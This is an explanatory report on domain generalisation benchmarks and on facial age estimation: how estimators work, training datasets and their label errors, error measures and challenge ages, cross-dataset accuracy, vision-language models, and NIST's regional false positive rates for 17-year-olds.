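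*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) extends the argument for concept shift, where the relation between input and answer differs between domains. Its theory favours a model that uses information about the domain to adapt its predictions over one that applies the same rule everywhere. In the earlier income example, that information could be local wages. The approach helps only if developers have the information for the new place.

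A developer can match the method to the shift only if they know the shift in advance. Wiles and colleagues still recommend research on methods that use such knowledge, since a single method seems unlikely to work for every shift.

Weight averaging, which needs no domain labels, may also help developers choose better settings without data from the place of use. Yu and colleagues describe work in which validation accuracy tracked accuracy on new domains more closely for averaged models than for single models.

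The usual explanation for weight averaging, that it finds flat regions of the loss and these generalise better, is less secure. If it were right, a method that searches for flat regions directly should do at least as well. Yet Yu and colleagues report that one such method, sharpness-aware minimisation, did not outperform the averaging method SWAD, and that combining the two made SWAD's results worse. Other work found that flatter solutions generalised worse to new distributions. Averaging may therefore help for some other reason.

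### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training is still the baseline that new methods have to beat, and researchers have improved it too. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* calls the success of ordinary training on pooled data a "persistent puzzle". It quotes a 2025 paper's claim that ERM++, a version of ordinary training with additional tuning, outperforms all recent methods on DomainBed.

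DomainBed also remains in use. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows its procedure, including the same ResNet-50 and training-domain validation, on the five datasets without digits. This makes results easier to compare with older ones but keeps the benchmark's weaknesses. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), motivated by DomainBed's result, extends the question to models that combine several types of input.

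New methods do rank better in the papers that introduce them. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced a method that favours training steps that reduce the loss in several domains at once, and reported that it ranked second among ten methods on DomainBed. But small differences in such rankings may disappear when the experiments are repeated. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated two of DomainBed's experiments and got different results for the method CORAL.

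| Accuracy in per cent | OfficeHome, DomainBed | OfficeHome, repeated | TerraIncognita, DomainBed | TerraIncognita, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 67.1 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| CORAL | 68.7 | 67.3 | 47.6 | 41.6 |

CORAL nearly lost its lead on OfficeHome and fell more than seven points behind on TerraIncognita. The paper proposes a competing method, so there was less reason to tune CORAL well. Even so, a six-point difference between two runs of the same method is far larger than the average differences between most methods in DomainBed.

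### What a sound test requires

Yu and colleagues warn that information about the test data can leak into a comparison through the choice of settings or pretraining. They also argue that researchers should identify which kind of shift a dataset contains. Image benchmarks contain mostly covariate shifts, while concept shifts were common in WHYSHIFT, a benchmark of tables with 22 settings. A method that works best on photographs of new objects may therefore be a poor choice for credit records.

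A higher score on new data doesn't by itself show better out-of-distribution generalisation. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on familiar data and 70% on new data, and a larger network reaches 94% and 74%. The larger network is more useful on both kinds of data, but its accuracy still falls by 20 points on new data. A smaller fall isn't enough to show better generalisation either. A third model with 72% and 68% loses only four points, mainly because it is bad at the original task. Yu and colleagues point out that strong regularisation can produce such a result, so researchers need to report accuracy on both familiar and new data.

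The way results are summarised also matters. DomainBed averages over test domains, which suits a developer who cares about typical performance, whereas tests of subpopulation shift usually report performance on the worst group. Yu and colleagues would also like tests to identify the inputs for which a model is safe or risky to use. They note that a dataset's labelled domains may not include the most difficult shift, since dividing the same data differently could produce a larger one.

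### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

Large pretrained models complicate all these comparisons. Wiles and colleagues cite CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, as an example of a model that does well on many standard image datasets. One explanation is that diverse training data make a model robust, because a cue that works in only one lighting, style or background is less useful when the data contain many.

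Zhang and colleagues found some direct, small-scale evidence for this. They altered one input in the intensive-care data so that it predicted the outcome in the training regions, more strongly in some than in others, and predicted the opposite in the test region. When they doubled the differences in strength between the training regions, ordinary training's AUC rose from 0.388 to 0.556. The shortcut was still harmful, but the model relied on it less when the training data were more varied.

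Another explanation is that the model's earlier training included similar pictures. The experiment with the filtered web collection supports this for artistic styles. The two explanations are compatible, because a more diverse collection is more likely to include something close to any given test image. But they predict different results for a population that the collection does not cover. The model should do well there if diversity has taught it to ignore irrelevant differences in general, but it may not if its success depends on similar examples.

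Earlier exposure can also affect DomainBed's results, because its networks for photos and drawings were pretrained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues describe studies in which training only a new final layer on fixed pretrained features beat full fine-tuning and some domain generalisation methods. This suggests the best scores came from using the pretraining well rather than from learning to generalise between the benchmark's domains.

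Some researchers have run DomainBed without pretrained weights to test the methods separately from pretraining. However, training large networks from scratch takes a lot of computing, and the results may not apply to developers who will use pretraining anyway. Another option is to test models on new photographs. ObjectNet uses photographs taken for the dataset, so models that already existed could not have trained on them. Later training sets collected from the web may include these photographs or similar ones, which could make the test less useful.

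Scale alone did not solve the problem for language models in the tests that Yu and colleagues review. GPT-3.5 was far better than GPT-3 at standard language tasks, but only slightly better on GLUE-X, a benchmark of language tasks with text from new sources. It also failed to beat the much smaller ELECTRA-large on GLUE-X. These models are now several generations old, so we can't tell from these results how current ones would do.

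When a model is trained on a large part of the web, calling a test picture "unseen" can mean that the picture itself was not in the training set, that nothing from its source was, or that nothing similar was. Removing exact copies of the test pictures ensures only the first, which is the weakest. A photograph taken yesterday is new, but if it shows a common object in ordinary light, the model may have trained on thousands like it. This is not a disadvantage for a buyer whose users have similar pictures. However, high accuracy on public photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on images that rarely appear online, such as a hospital's private scans.

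## How does a facial age estimator work?

A facial age estimator is software that takes a photograph of a face and returns an age in years. Several American states require social media or adult websites to check their users' ages, and facial age estimation is one way to do so.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), by the team that tests age estimators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes age estimation from face recognition. Face recognition compares two photographs to find out whether they show the same person, so someone has to store the first one. An age estimator needs only one photograph, which the operator can delete afterwards. However, *FP-Age* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2021) notes that several age estimators started from a network trained for face recognition.

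Real age is the time since birth. *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016) defines apparent age as the age that other people perceive from the picture. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (Paplhám and Franc, 2023) points out that a model could in principle predict apparent age without error, because observers base their guesses on the photograph alone. Real age can't be predicted without error, because how old a person looks also depends on their genes and way of life, which a photograph doesn't fully show. Legal age limits concern real age, so even the best possible estimator would make some errors.

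### From photograph to estimate

A typical estimator works in five steps:

1. A face detector finds the face and draws a box around it.
2. Alignment software locates landmarks such as the eyes, then rotates, shifts and scales the picture to put them in standard positions.
3. The software crops the picture to the head or part of the face, resizes it (often to 256 by 256 pixels) and standardises its colour values.
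4. A neural network turns the pixels into features.
5. An output layer turns the features into an age.

A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones. If the detector picks out a bystander, the estimator returns the bystander's age.

### Four ways to predict an age

Regression treats age as a quantity. The model's output layer gives a single number, and training reduces the squared or absolute difference between that number and the true age. Lin and colleagues consider regression relatively unstable because outliers can cause large errors. A regression model can also return a negative age.

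Classification treats each year of age as a separate category. The output layer gives a probability for every year, and training raises the probability of the correct one. *DEX* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015) took this approach. However, the usual classification loss ignores the order of the years. For a 17-year-old, the loss is the same whether the network puts the remaining probability on 18 or on 60.

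The software then has to turn the probabilities into one age. The network might give a face a 20% chance of being 16, 35% of being 17, 20% of being 18, 15% of being 19 and 10% of being 30. The probability-weighted average is 18.6, but the median is 17. With an age limit of 18, the two rules lead to opposite decisions about the same person. Lin and colleagues use the average. Paplhám and Franc choose the age with the lowest expected absolute error, which is the median.

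Label distributions teach the network that neighbouring ages look alike. Lin and colleagues replace the single correct year with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of two years. The target for a 17-year-old is then about 20% for age 17, 18% each for 16 and 18, 12% each for 15 and 19, and less for ages further away. With qₖ for the target probability of age k and pₖ for the network's, training minimises

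sum over all ages k of qₖ · log(qₖ / pₖ) + |estimated age − true age|.

The first part is zero when the network's probabilities match the bell curve, and the second is zero when the estimate is exactly right.

Ordinal methods split the task into yes-or-no questions about whether the person is older than 0, older than 1, and so on. For a 17-year-old, the correct answers are yes to the first 17 questions and no to the rest, so the number of yeses gives the age. The network's answers can contradict each other, for example by putting someone over 20 but not over 18. Paplhám and Franc describe a later version that prevents this by never letting the probability of a yes rise as the age being asked about increases.

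### Which choices affect accuracy

Paplhám and Franc changed one part of the pipeline at a time and recorded the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error in years. The table shows the lowest and highest MAE for each part on MORPH, a collection of police mugshots, and on CLAP2016, a smaller and more varied collection. They pretrained each model on celebrity photographs, trained it on one collection, and tested it on people from that collection.

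| What they changed | MORPH | CLAP2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (3 methods) | 2.78–2.81 | 4.49–4.68 |
| Crop (3 sizes) | 2.79–2.88 | 4.49–5.06 |
| Resolution (64, 128 or 256 pixels a side) | 2.81–3.33 | 4.49–11.34 |
| Neural network (4 types) | 2.81–4.35 | 4.06–8.55 |
| Output layer and loss (8 methods) | 2.78–2.83 | 4.13–4.65 |

Changing the output layer and loss made almost no difference on MORPH and about half a year's difference on CLAP2016. Across all the collections, none of the specialised methods was significantly better than plain classification with a pretrained network. Three of them did better than plain classification when the network started from random weights.

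Pretraining mattered more. The worst network in the table, a vision transformer, had an MAE of 8.55 years on CLAP2016, while another vision transformer, pretrained on 50 million faces from the web, had an MAE of 3.38. On MORPH, however, the pretrained network's MAE was 3.04, slightly worse than the usual network's 2.81. Paplhám and Franc suggest that its fixed features don't suit MORPH's mugshots because these differ too much from web pictures.

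Earlier papers had reported steady progress from new loss functions, but many tested on people who were also in the training data. MORPH contains about four photographs per person, and most researchers split the photographs at random. A network could then do well by recognising someone whose age it had already learned. In Paplhám and Franc's survey, only about 10% of the papers using MORPH kept each person's photographs together. When Paplhám and Franc kept them together and changed only the loss function, the methods performed about equally well.

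### The main training collections

The table combines descriptions from *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic, 2018), *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (Yip, Bingham and colleagues, 2018), and Paplhám and Franc.

| Collection | Who is in it | Source of the ages | Known problems with the ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | 13,617 people under arrest, about two-thirds of them Black men, aged 16 to 77 | birth dates in arrest records, mostly self-reported | 1,779 people have conflicting birth dates |
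| AFAD | users of RenRen, a social network popular with Asian students; mostly under 30 | birth dates in user accounts | nobody verified the dates |
| UTKFace | a broader range of faces than MORPH or AFAD | estimates by DEX, which people then checked | labels may repeat DEX's errors |
| AgeDB | 568 people, on average photographed over a span of 50 years | year of the photograph minus year of birth, collected by hand | either year may be wrong |
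| IMDB-WIKI | 20,284 celebrities, with an average age of about 32 | details on IMDb and Wikipedia | many ages belong to someone else in the picture |

The age labels in AgeDB and AFAD are the year of the photo minus the year of birth, so each is either the person's correct age or one year too high. Someone born in December 2000 and photographed in January 2017 is labelled 17 but was still 16.

The birth date errors in MORPH can be large, with one person's recorded dates differing by 32 years in the worst case, but they affect few photographs. Yip and colleagues corrected or set aside the birth dates for about 5% of the 55,134 images. They could find errors only where a person's records disagreed, so they would have missed anyone who always gave the same false date.

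IMDB-WIKI has more serious problems. It contains 523,051 photographs, and *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025) still lists it among the most widely used collections, along with UTKFace. Lin and colleagues traced many of its errors to the face detector. When a picture showed several people, the software kept the face with the highest detection score, which favoured large, frontal, middle-aged faces. A picture of a child actor with a parent could therefore pair the parent's face with the child's age. The people in the collection are also mainly aged 20 to 40 and largely white, according to *Regression with Uncertainty Quantification in Large Scale Complex Data* (2019).

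Cleaning the labels can introduce new biases. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) started with 150,000 of the IMDb images and removed those whose label differed by more than ten years from a commercial program's estimate, which left 60,000. This removes many wrong labels, but also correct ones for people whose age the program estimates badly. Lin and colleagues instead searched all of a celebrity's pictures for the celebrity's own face.

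The cleaning method can greatly affect accuracy on some pictures. Paplhám and Franc trained the same network once with Lin and colleagues' labels and once with those from *Learning CNNs from Weakly annotated facial images*. The overall MAE on other collections was nearly the same, at 6.36 and 6.28 years. But on FG-NET, a set of family-album photographs that includes newborns, it was 6.1 years with the first set of labels and 10.3 with the second.

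### Why photographs of children are scarce

Most of these collections contain few children because of where the pictures came from. The youngest people in MORPH are 16, RenRen had a minimum age of 15, and most of the celebrities in IMDB-WIKI are adults.

Privacy law also makes it harder to collect new pictures. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires regulators to protect information that websites collect from children and to give parents more control over it, so a developer who wants children's photographs with reliable birth dates will often need the parents' cooperation.

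The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) focused on age estimation because access to training and test data was such a prominent problem there. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the study concluded that the market was unlikely to solve the problem alone. Some firms are trying to supply more data. Biometric Update's *New facial age estimation training datasets from Unidata capture kids, teens aging* describes a commercial collection, about a twentieth the size of IMDB-WIKI, with more than 26,000 images of people aged 7 to 21. Test data are limited too. Hanaoka and colleagues used visa photographs from one country, Mexico, to measure accuracy for children.

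### Measures of error

The error for one person is the estimated age minus the true age. From these errors, researchers calculate several measures:

- MAE is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.
- Mean error is the average with the sign included, so a positive value means that estimates are too high on average.
- The share within three years is the proportion of people whose error is smaller than three years in either direction.
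- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people under the legal age whom the system accepts as old enough.

Many systems accept only people whose estimated age reaches a challenge age, which is set above the legal age. Anyone with a lower estimate has to prove their age in another way. Hanaoka and colleagues describe 25 as a common challenge age where the legal age is 18.

The next table compares three invented estimators on ten people who are all exactly 17.

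| | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | all 14.5 | all 18.5 | nine at 17, one at 27 |
| MAE (years) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean error (years) | −2.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Share within three years | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| FPR with a threshold of 18 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| FPR with a challenge age of 25 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Estimator A has the highest MAE but never accepts a 17-year-old. Estimator C has the lowest MAE but is the only one that accepts anyone at a challenge age of 25. Hanaoka and colleagues consider MAE unsuitable for judging age checks because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high. Mean error can also mislead, since an estimator that overestimates teenagers' ages by three years and underestimates pensioners' by three years may have a mean error of zero.

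A higher challenge age reduces the FPR but inconveniences more adults. Hanaoka and colleagues tested an algorithm from the company Regula on photographs from immigration offices, with a legal age of 18. Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 reduced the average FPR, which gave most weight to 17-year-olds, from 2.1% to 0.3%. It also increased the share of adults who would need another check from 6.9% to 12.6%.

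### The pull towards the training average

Training a model for a low average error can push its estimates towards the most common ages in the training data. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers and a model much simpler than a neural network.

Let the ages in the training population follow a bell curve with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 12 years. The estimator gets a reading from each face, equal to the true age plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4 years. It then combines this reading with the population average:

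estimate = 35 + w · (reading − 35).

With w = 1, the estimator trusts the reading completely, and with w = 0 it always answers 35. The mean squared error is

(1 − w)² · 144 + w² · 16.

The first term is the cost of moving people's estimates towards 35, and the second is the cost of trusting an imperfect reading. Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = 144 / (144 + 16) = 0.9.

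Because both distributions are bell curves, this weight also gives the lowest MAE. Readings for 17-year-olds average 17, so their estimates average 35 + 0.9 · (17 − 35) = 18.8. If the readings had a larger error of 8 years, the best weight would fall to 0.69 and the average estimate for 17-year-olds would rise to 22.5.

| | Reading error of 4 years | Reading error of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for a 17-year-old | 18.8 | 22.5 |
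| Average estimate for a 60-year-old | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| MAE using the reading alone | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| MAE using the best weight | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 17-year-olds accepted at 25, reading alone | 2% | 16% |
| 17-year-olds accepted at 25, best weight | 4% | 33% |

The best weight lowers the MAE but roughly doubles the share of 17-year-olds who pass a challenge age of 25. The mean error over the whole training population is still zero, because the overestimates for young people balance the underestimates for older ones.

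Real estimators show a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* analyses NIST's results and reports that estimators broadly tend to overestimate younger people's ages and underestimate older people's. Two of the most accurate algorithms, from the companies ROC and Yoti, clearly overestimated teenagers' ages. This fits the calculation but does not prove that the pull is the cause, because other problems, such as wrong labels, could have a similar effect.

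The pull also causes errors under label shift, when the mix of ages changes but faces of each age look the same. If the estimator in the illustration were used on a population with an average age of 20, its estimates would be too high by an average of 1.5 years with the more precise readings and 4.6 years with the less precise ones.

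## What happens when an age estimator meets another photo collection?

An age estimator with an average error of three years on new people from its training collection can be wrong by nine years or more on another collection. Paplhám and Franc (preprint 2023, conference paper 2024) measured this drop in accuracy on seven public collections. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 neural network separately on each of six collections and tested each version on all seven. They used the seventh, the family-album collection FG-NET, only for testing because it has only about 1,000 pictures.

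Each version had first trained on ImageNet and then on the celebrity photographs in IMDB-WIKI. The table gives the MAE in years for plain classification. Bold figures are for new people from the collection used for fine-tuning, and the last row is for a network with no fine-tuning after IMDB-WIKI. CACD2000 is a collection of celebrities aged 14 to 62.

| Fine-tuned on | AgeDB | AFAD | CACD2000 | CLAP2016 | FG-NET | MORPH | UTKFace |
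|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | **5.81** | 7.83 | 5.90 | 6.83 | 10.82 | 4.83 | 8.45 |
| AFAD | 15.70 | **3.14** | 9.54 | 8.96 | 10.92 | 6.80 | 12.10 |
| CACD2000 | 9.66 | 10.70 | **3.96** | 8.42 | 17.45 | 7.21 | 11.16 |
| CLAP2016 | 7.35 | 5.41 | 6.65 | **4.49** | 5.92 | 4.96 | 5.74 |
| MORPH | 9.66 | 6.69 | 8.53 | 6.90 | 9.45 | **2.81** | 8.97 |
| UTKFace | 6.61 | 5.51 | 6.56 | 4.82 | 4.78 | 5.09 | **4.38** |
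| Nothing further | 6.44 | 6.86 | 5.81 | 6.24 | 10.32 | 4.94 | 8.31 |

The network fine-tuned on MORPH has an error of 2.81 years on new mugshots and 9.66 years on AgeDB. Part of the increase is due to AgeDB being harder, as even a network fine-tuned on AgeDB has an error of 5.81 years there. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for about 3.9 of the 6.9 extra years. By the same calculation, unfamiliarity adds only 0.8 years to the error of the network fine-tuned on UTKFace when it is tested on AgeDB and 0.3 on CLAP2016, but 2.3 on MORPH.

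Fine-tuning on a narrow collection can also make a network less accurate on others. The network trained only on IMDB-WIKI had an error of 6.44 years on AgeDB, but fine-tuning on MORPH raised this to 9.66 and fine-tuning on AFAD raised it to 15.70. Fine-tuning on UTKFace more than halved the error on FG-NET but slightly increased it on AgeDB and CACD2000. Those last two collections consist of celebrity photos, like IMDB-WIKI, so some of the same people may appear in the pretraining and test pictures.

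### Why some collections transfer better

Networks fine-tuned on UTKFace or CLAP2016 had the lowest average errors on the other six collections, at 5.6 and 6.0 years. Paplhám and Franc attribute this to the wider range of images in these two collections. They name AFAD and MORPH as the worst for transfer, with averages of 10.7 and 8.4 years for plain classification, although the average for CACD2000 was 10.8.

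CLAP2016, a varied collection of fewer than 8,000 pictures, was much more useful for transfer than AFAD and CACD2000, which are uniform collections of more than 150,000 each. The number of pictures therefore doesn't explain the ranking.

The collections differ in several ways at once. AFAD consists mainly of photos of young Asian people, so a network fine-tuned on it gets few examples of older faces or of other populations. CACD2000 has nobody under 14, which probably explains much of the 17.45-year error on FG-NET, which includes babies and children. MORPH contains mugshots, mostly of Black men, while AgeDB contains pictures of celebrities, so both the people and the photography differ. The accuracy of the age labels also varies.

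These tests therefore can't show how much of a loss of accuracy comes from the people and how much from the photography. To separate the two, researchers would have to photograph different populations in the same way, or the same people in different ways.

### Changing the loss and the pretraining

Paplhám and Franc repeated the tests with eight combinations of output layer and loss, including regression, label distributions and an ordinal method. They ranked the methods on each collection and checked whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. Across collections, no specialised method was significantly better than plain classification, with or without pretraining. DomainBed had found a similar result for domain generalisation methods.

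The choice of loss mattered for some pairs of collections, but not consistently. For models trained on AFAD and tested on AgeDB, the ordinal method reduced the error from 15.70 to 12.08 years. For models trained on CACD2000 and tested on AgeDB, it increased the error from 9.66 to 10.43 years. With so few collections, the statistical test could have missed a small but consistent gain. The researchers also used each method's original settings without tuning them, so a method might have done better with tuning.

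Pretraining on faces usually had a larger effect. Networks fine-tuned on UTKFace and tested on AgeDB had an error of 9.58 years when trained from random weights, 8.88 with ImageNet pretraining, and 6.61 when pretraining on the faces in IMDB-WIKI was added. There were exceptions. For example, adding IMDB-WIKI raised the error from 8.50 to 10.70 years for networks fine-tuned on CACD2000 and tested on AFAD.

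The researchers also tested FaRL, the network pretrained on 50 million web faces, with its features fixed. It was significantly better overall, both within and across collections, but not in every case. When trained on CLAP2016, it reduced the error on UTKFace from 5.74 to 4.85 years, but when trained on AgeDB, it increased the error on CLAP2016 from 6.83 to 9.32 years.

FaRL was less accurate than the ResNet-50 on MORPH only when both were trained on MORPH. When both were trained on any of the other five collections, FaRL was slightly more accurate there. This suggests that FaRL's fixed features work reasonably well on MORPH's mugshots but can't adapt to them as closely as a fully fine-tuned network can. FaRL also differs from the ResNet-50 in its design and training method, so its larger pretraining set may not be the only reason for its results.

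### When the same people appear in training and test

Most earlier papers that used MORPH split its photographs at random, which let networks recognise people from training. Suppose someone has four pictures, each with an 80% chance of going into the training set. If one is in the test set, the chance that none of the other three is in the training set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test pictures of such people therefore show someone the network has trained on, often at the same age.

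*MetaAge* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists published results for several methods on MORPH, split at random. Paplhám and Franc tested three of the same methods but kept all of each person's pictures in the same part of the split.

| Method | MAE published for random splits | MAE with people kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Label distributions (DLDL) | 2.42 | 2.81 |
| Penalty on the mean and spread of the predicted ages | 2.16 | 2.83 |
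| Label distributions with a penalty on the final estimate (DLDL-v2) | 1.97 | 2.82 |

The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 0.45 years to 0.02. The two sets of results come from different networks and training settings, so shared identities may not explain the whole difference. But shared identities can still make a method look more accurate than it would be on strangers, the people an age check has to assess.

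### Two claims of better transfer

Two earlier papers reported that a new method did improve results on other collections. Akbari, Awais and colleagues (2020), in *A Flatter Loss for Bias Mitigation in Cross-Dataset Facial Age Estimation*, proposed a new way to compare the network's age probabilities pₖ with the target probabilities qₖ. With their recommended setting, the loss is almost equal to

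1 − sum over all ages k of √(pₖ · qₖ).

Akbari and colleagues use a loss that is 0 when the predicted and labelled age distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The usual loss for label distributions has no upper limit, so a wrong label can have a much larger influence on training. They argue that their loss also has gentler slopes, which should lead training to a solution that generalises better. However, the theory they cite covers new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't guarantee better results on another photo collection.

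They trained on AgeDB, UTKFace and 23,876 additional web pictures, mostly chosen to add people under 20 and over 70. They then tested six losses on four other collections, using the same network each time. The table compares their loss with plain classification and with DLDL-v2, which they considered its strongest competitor.

| Test collection | Plain classification | DLDL-v2 | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
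| FG-NET | 3.57 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| MORPH | 6.54 | 5.80 | 5.69 |
| FACES (posed expressions) | 6.59 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| SC-FACE (mostly surveillance cameras) | 6.19 | 6.52 | 5.41 |

Most of the new loss's lead over DLDL-v2 comes from the surveillance pictures. On the other three collections, the lead is at most 0.11 years. The paper reports no significance test, so these small differences could be due to chance. Paplhám and Franc didn't test this loss, and a gain on surveillance pictures would not contradict their finding that other losses gave no consistent advantage.

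MetaAge adapts its age estimator to each person, on the idea that people who look alike may age in similar ways. A face recognition network first describes the person's face, and a second network uses that description to adjust the weights of the estimator's output layer. After training on MORPH, MetaAge had an error of 5.25 years on FG-NET, compared with 5.45 for DLDL and 5.73 for DEX, the early classification method.

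Li and colleagues tested only this one pair of collections, and MetaAge's error was just 0.2 years lower than DLDL's. For the same pair and the same loss, Paplhám and Franc's network had an error of 9.44 years, compared with 5.45 in Li and colleagues' study. That difference is twenty times as large as MetaAge's lead. Differences in pretraining could explain much of it, since Paplhám and Franc's own error on FG-NET varied by more than four years depending on how the IMDB-WIKI labels had been cleaned.

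MetaAge's results on MORPH itself are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues split the pictures at random, so the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and MetaAge may benefit especially from this overlap because it uses face recognition features. But it also beat its own baseline on CLAP2016, where few people appear more than once, so repeated identities are unlikely to explain all of its gains.

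### Asking a general-purpose model

Another approach is to use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. A user can show it a face and ask for the person's age without training it for the task. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.2 Vision this way on UTKFace and FG-NET.

In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), Athar, Koner and colleagues tested three newer models alongside SwinAge, an estimator they built for India's national identity system. Google's Gemma 4 was the most accurate of the three on every collection except AFAD. The table compares Gemma 4 with the network that transferred best in Paplhám and Franc's plain classification tests, and with versions of SwinAge fine-tuned on each test collection.

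| Test collection | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on UTKFace | Gemma 4, asked directly | SwinAge fine-tuned on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | 6.61 | 6.65 | 4.21 |
| AFAD | 5.51 | 5.39 | 2.88 |
| CACD2000 | 6.56 | 6.30 | 3.62 |
| FG-NET | 4.78 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| MORPH | 5.09 | 4.53 | 1.57 |
| Indian identity photographs | not tested | 4.16 | 2.94 |

On the five public collections, Gemma 4's average error was 5.4 years, slightly below the older network's 5.7 but almost twice SwinAge's 2.9. General-purpose models have therefore made it easier to get a usable estimate for an unfamiliar collection, but they are still less accurate than models trained on similar pictures.

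Small differences in the table mean little, because the studies used different test procedures. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured an error of 5.23 years for a compressed version of Gemma 4 on a sample of FG-NET, a year more than Athar and colleagues did. The compression may have contributed to the difference.

Imgrund and colleagues also found that vision-language models sometimes recognise a celebrity and give an age associated with that person instead of judging the picture. Gemma 3 estimated Will Smith's age as 50 from a photograph taken when he was 32. The researchers measured this effect by comparing each model's answers with those of a specialised estimator that had probably trained on few celebrities. Answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from the estimator's by an average of 3.0 years on random celebrity pictures and 4.5 years on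 pictures of celebrities Gemini recognised. The increase was 1.2 years for Gemma 3 and less than half a year for the other four models.

As with repeated people in MORPH, the model uses identity as a shortcut. In MORPH this lowers the measured error because the age it supplies is usually right, whereas with celebrities it can raise the error because the model tends to give the person's recent age even for an old photograph. The shortcut can also affect the estimate for a stranger if the model mistakes them for someone famous. Telling the models to ignore who the person was did not help.

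Imgrund and colleagues had more success changing the models' internal activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between people the model recognised and people it didn't, then shifted the activations towards the pattern for unrecognised people. This reduced the error by an average of 10.8% across five models and two collections. The error fell most for Gemma 3 on FG-NET, from 8.36 to 6.24 years. For Gemma 4, it fell slightly on FG-NET but rose slightly on AgeDB.

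### Training on local pictures

The Indian identity photographs test age estimators on unfamiliar data more strictly than the public collections do, because the law forbids publishing them and they should therefore never have been in the training data of web-trained models. On these photographs, SwinFace, an existing face-analysis network, had an error of 6.99 years, compared with 4.16 years for Gemma 4. Athar and colleagues then produced SwinAge by keeping SwinFace's main features fixed and training its age-estimation layers on 1.45 million of the photographs, which reduced the error to 2.94 years. Adjusting the main features as well reduced the error by only another 0.03 years.

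The researchers also trained one model on the Indian pictures and six public collections together. On each collection, its error was 0.2 to 0.9 years higher than that of the version fine-tuned for that collection alone. The combined model's training data included examples from every collection in the comparison, so its results don't show how it would do on a new one.

The ages in the Indian data are those people declared when they enrolled, and some may be false. The error of 2.94 years is therefore measured against declared ages, not true ones. If the declared ages are wrong in consistent ways, a model trained on them can learn to reproduce those errors. This would give it an advantage over an outside model on this test, but not in estimating true age.

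## Why do age estimators err more on some populations?

Tests across photo collections can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the photography, because both differ between collections. NIST's age estimation test comes closer, because it includes photographs of people born in many countries, which officials took in much the same way. On those photographs, one algorithm accepted 6% of the 17-year-old men from one region and 84% of those from another. Which region fares worst depends on the algorithm, and researchers know little about why.

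### How NIST compares populations

Developers volunteer their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own computers. NIST calls this a "closed box" test, in which its researchers see the ages an algorithm returns but not how it arrives at them. They can therefore find that an algorithm does badly on a group without learning why. The algorithms are prototypes, so a product from the same company may behave differently.

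The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues covers 33 algorithms and about 11.5 million photographs from US government files. About 6.2 million come from visa applications in Mexico, 2.7 million from border crossings, 1.5 million from arrests and 1.1 million from interviews at immigration offices. The regional comparisons below use the immigration office photographs, in which people face the camera without glasses, under dedicated lighting and against a plain background.

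Hanaoka and colleagues use country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. They group 34 countries into six regions: East Africa, West Africa, East Asia, South-East Asia, South Asia and East Europe. They leave out countries such as the United Kingdom, France and the United States, where immigration from other continents makes birthplace a poor guide to ancestry.

The stand-in is crude because "West Africa" combines eight countries, and Nigeria alone has several large ethnic groups. Birthplace also doesn't show where someone grew up. A teenager born in Ghana may have moved to America as a baby or a month before the interview, and would have a different history of sun exposure, diet and illness in each case. The six regions also omit Latin America and the Middle East.

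The researchers did not grade skin colour from the photographs, because the colour in a picture depends on the light and the camera. A network might also use many other inherited features, such as the shape of the jaw or cheekbones, so a high error rate for West Africans does not measure the effect of dark skin.

### Which groups the algorithms accept too often

The table gives the false positive rate, in per cent, for 17-year-old men at a challenge age of 25. The number after each company's name is the version of its algorithm. The margins of error are at most five percentage points.

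| Algorithm | West Africa | East Africa | East Asia | South-East Asia | South Asia | East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology-000 | 84 | 76 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology-001 | 10 | 12 | 37 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Jumio-000 | 6 | 4 | 1.9 | 3 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Yoti-003 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Regula-000 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

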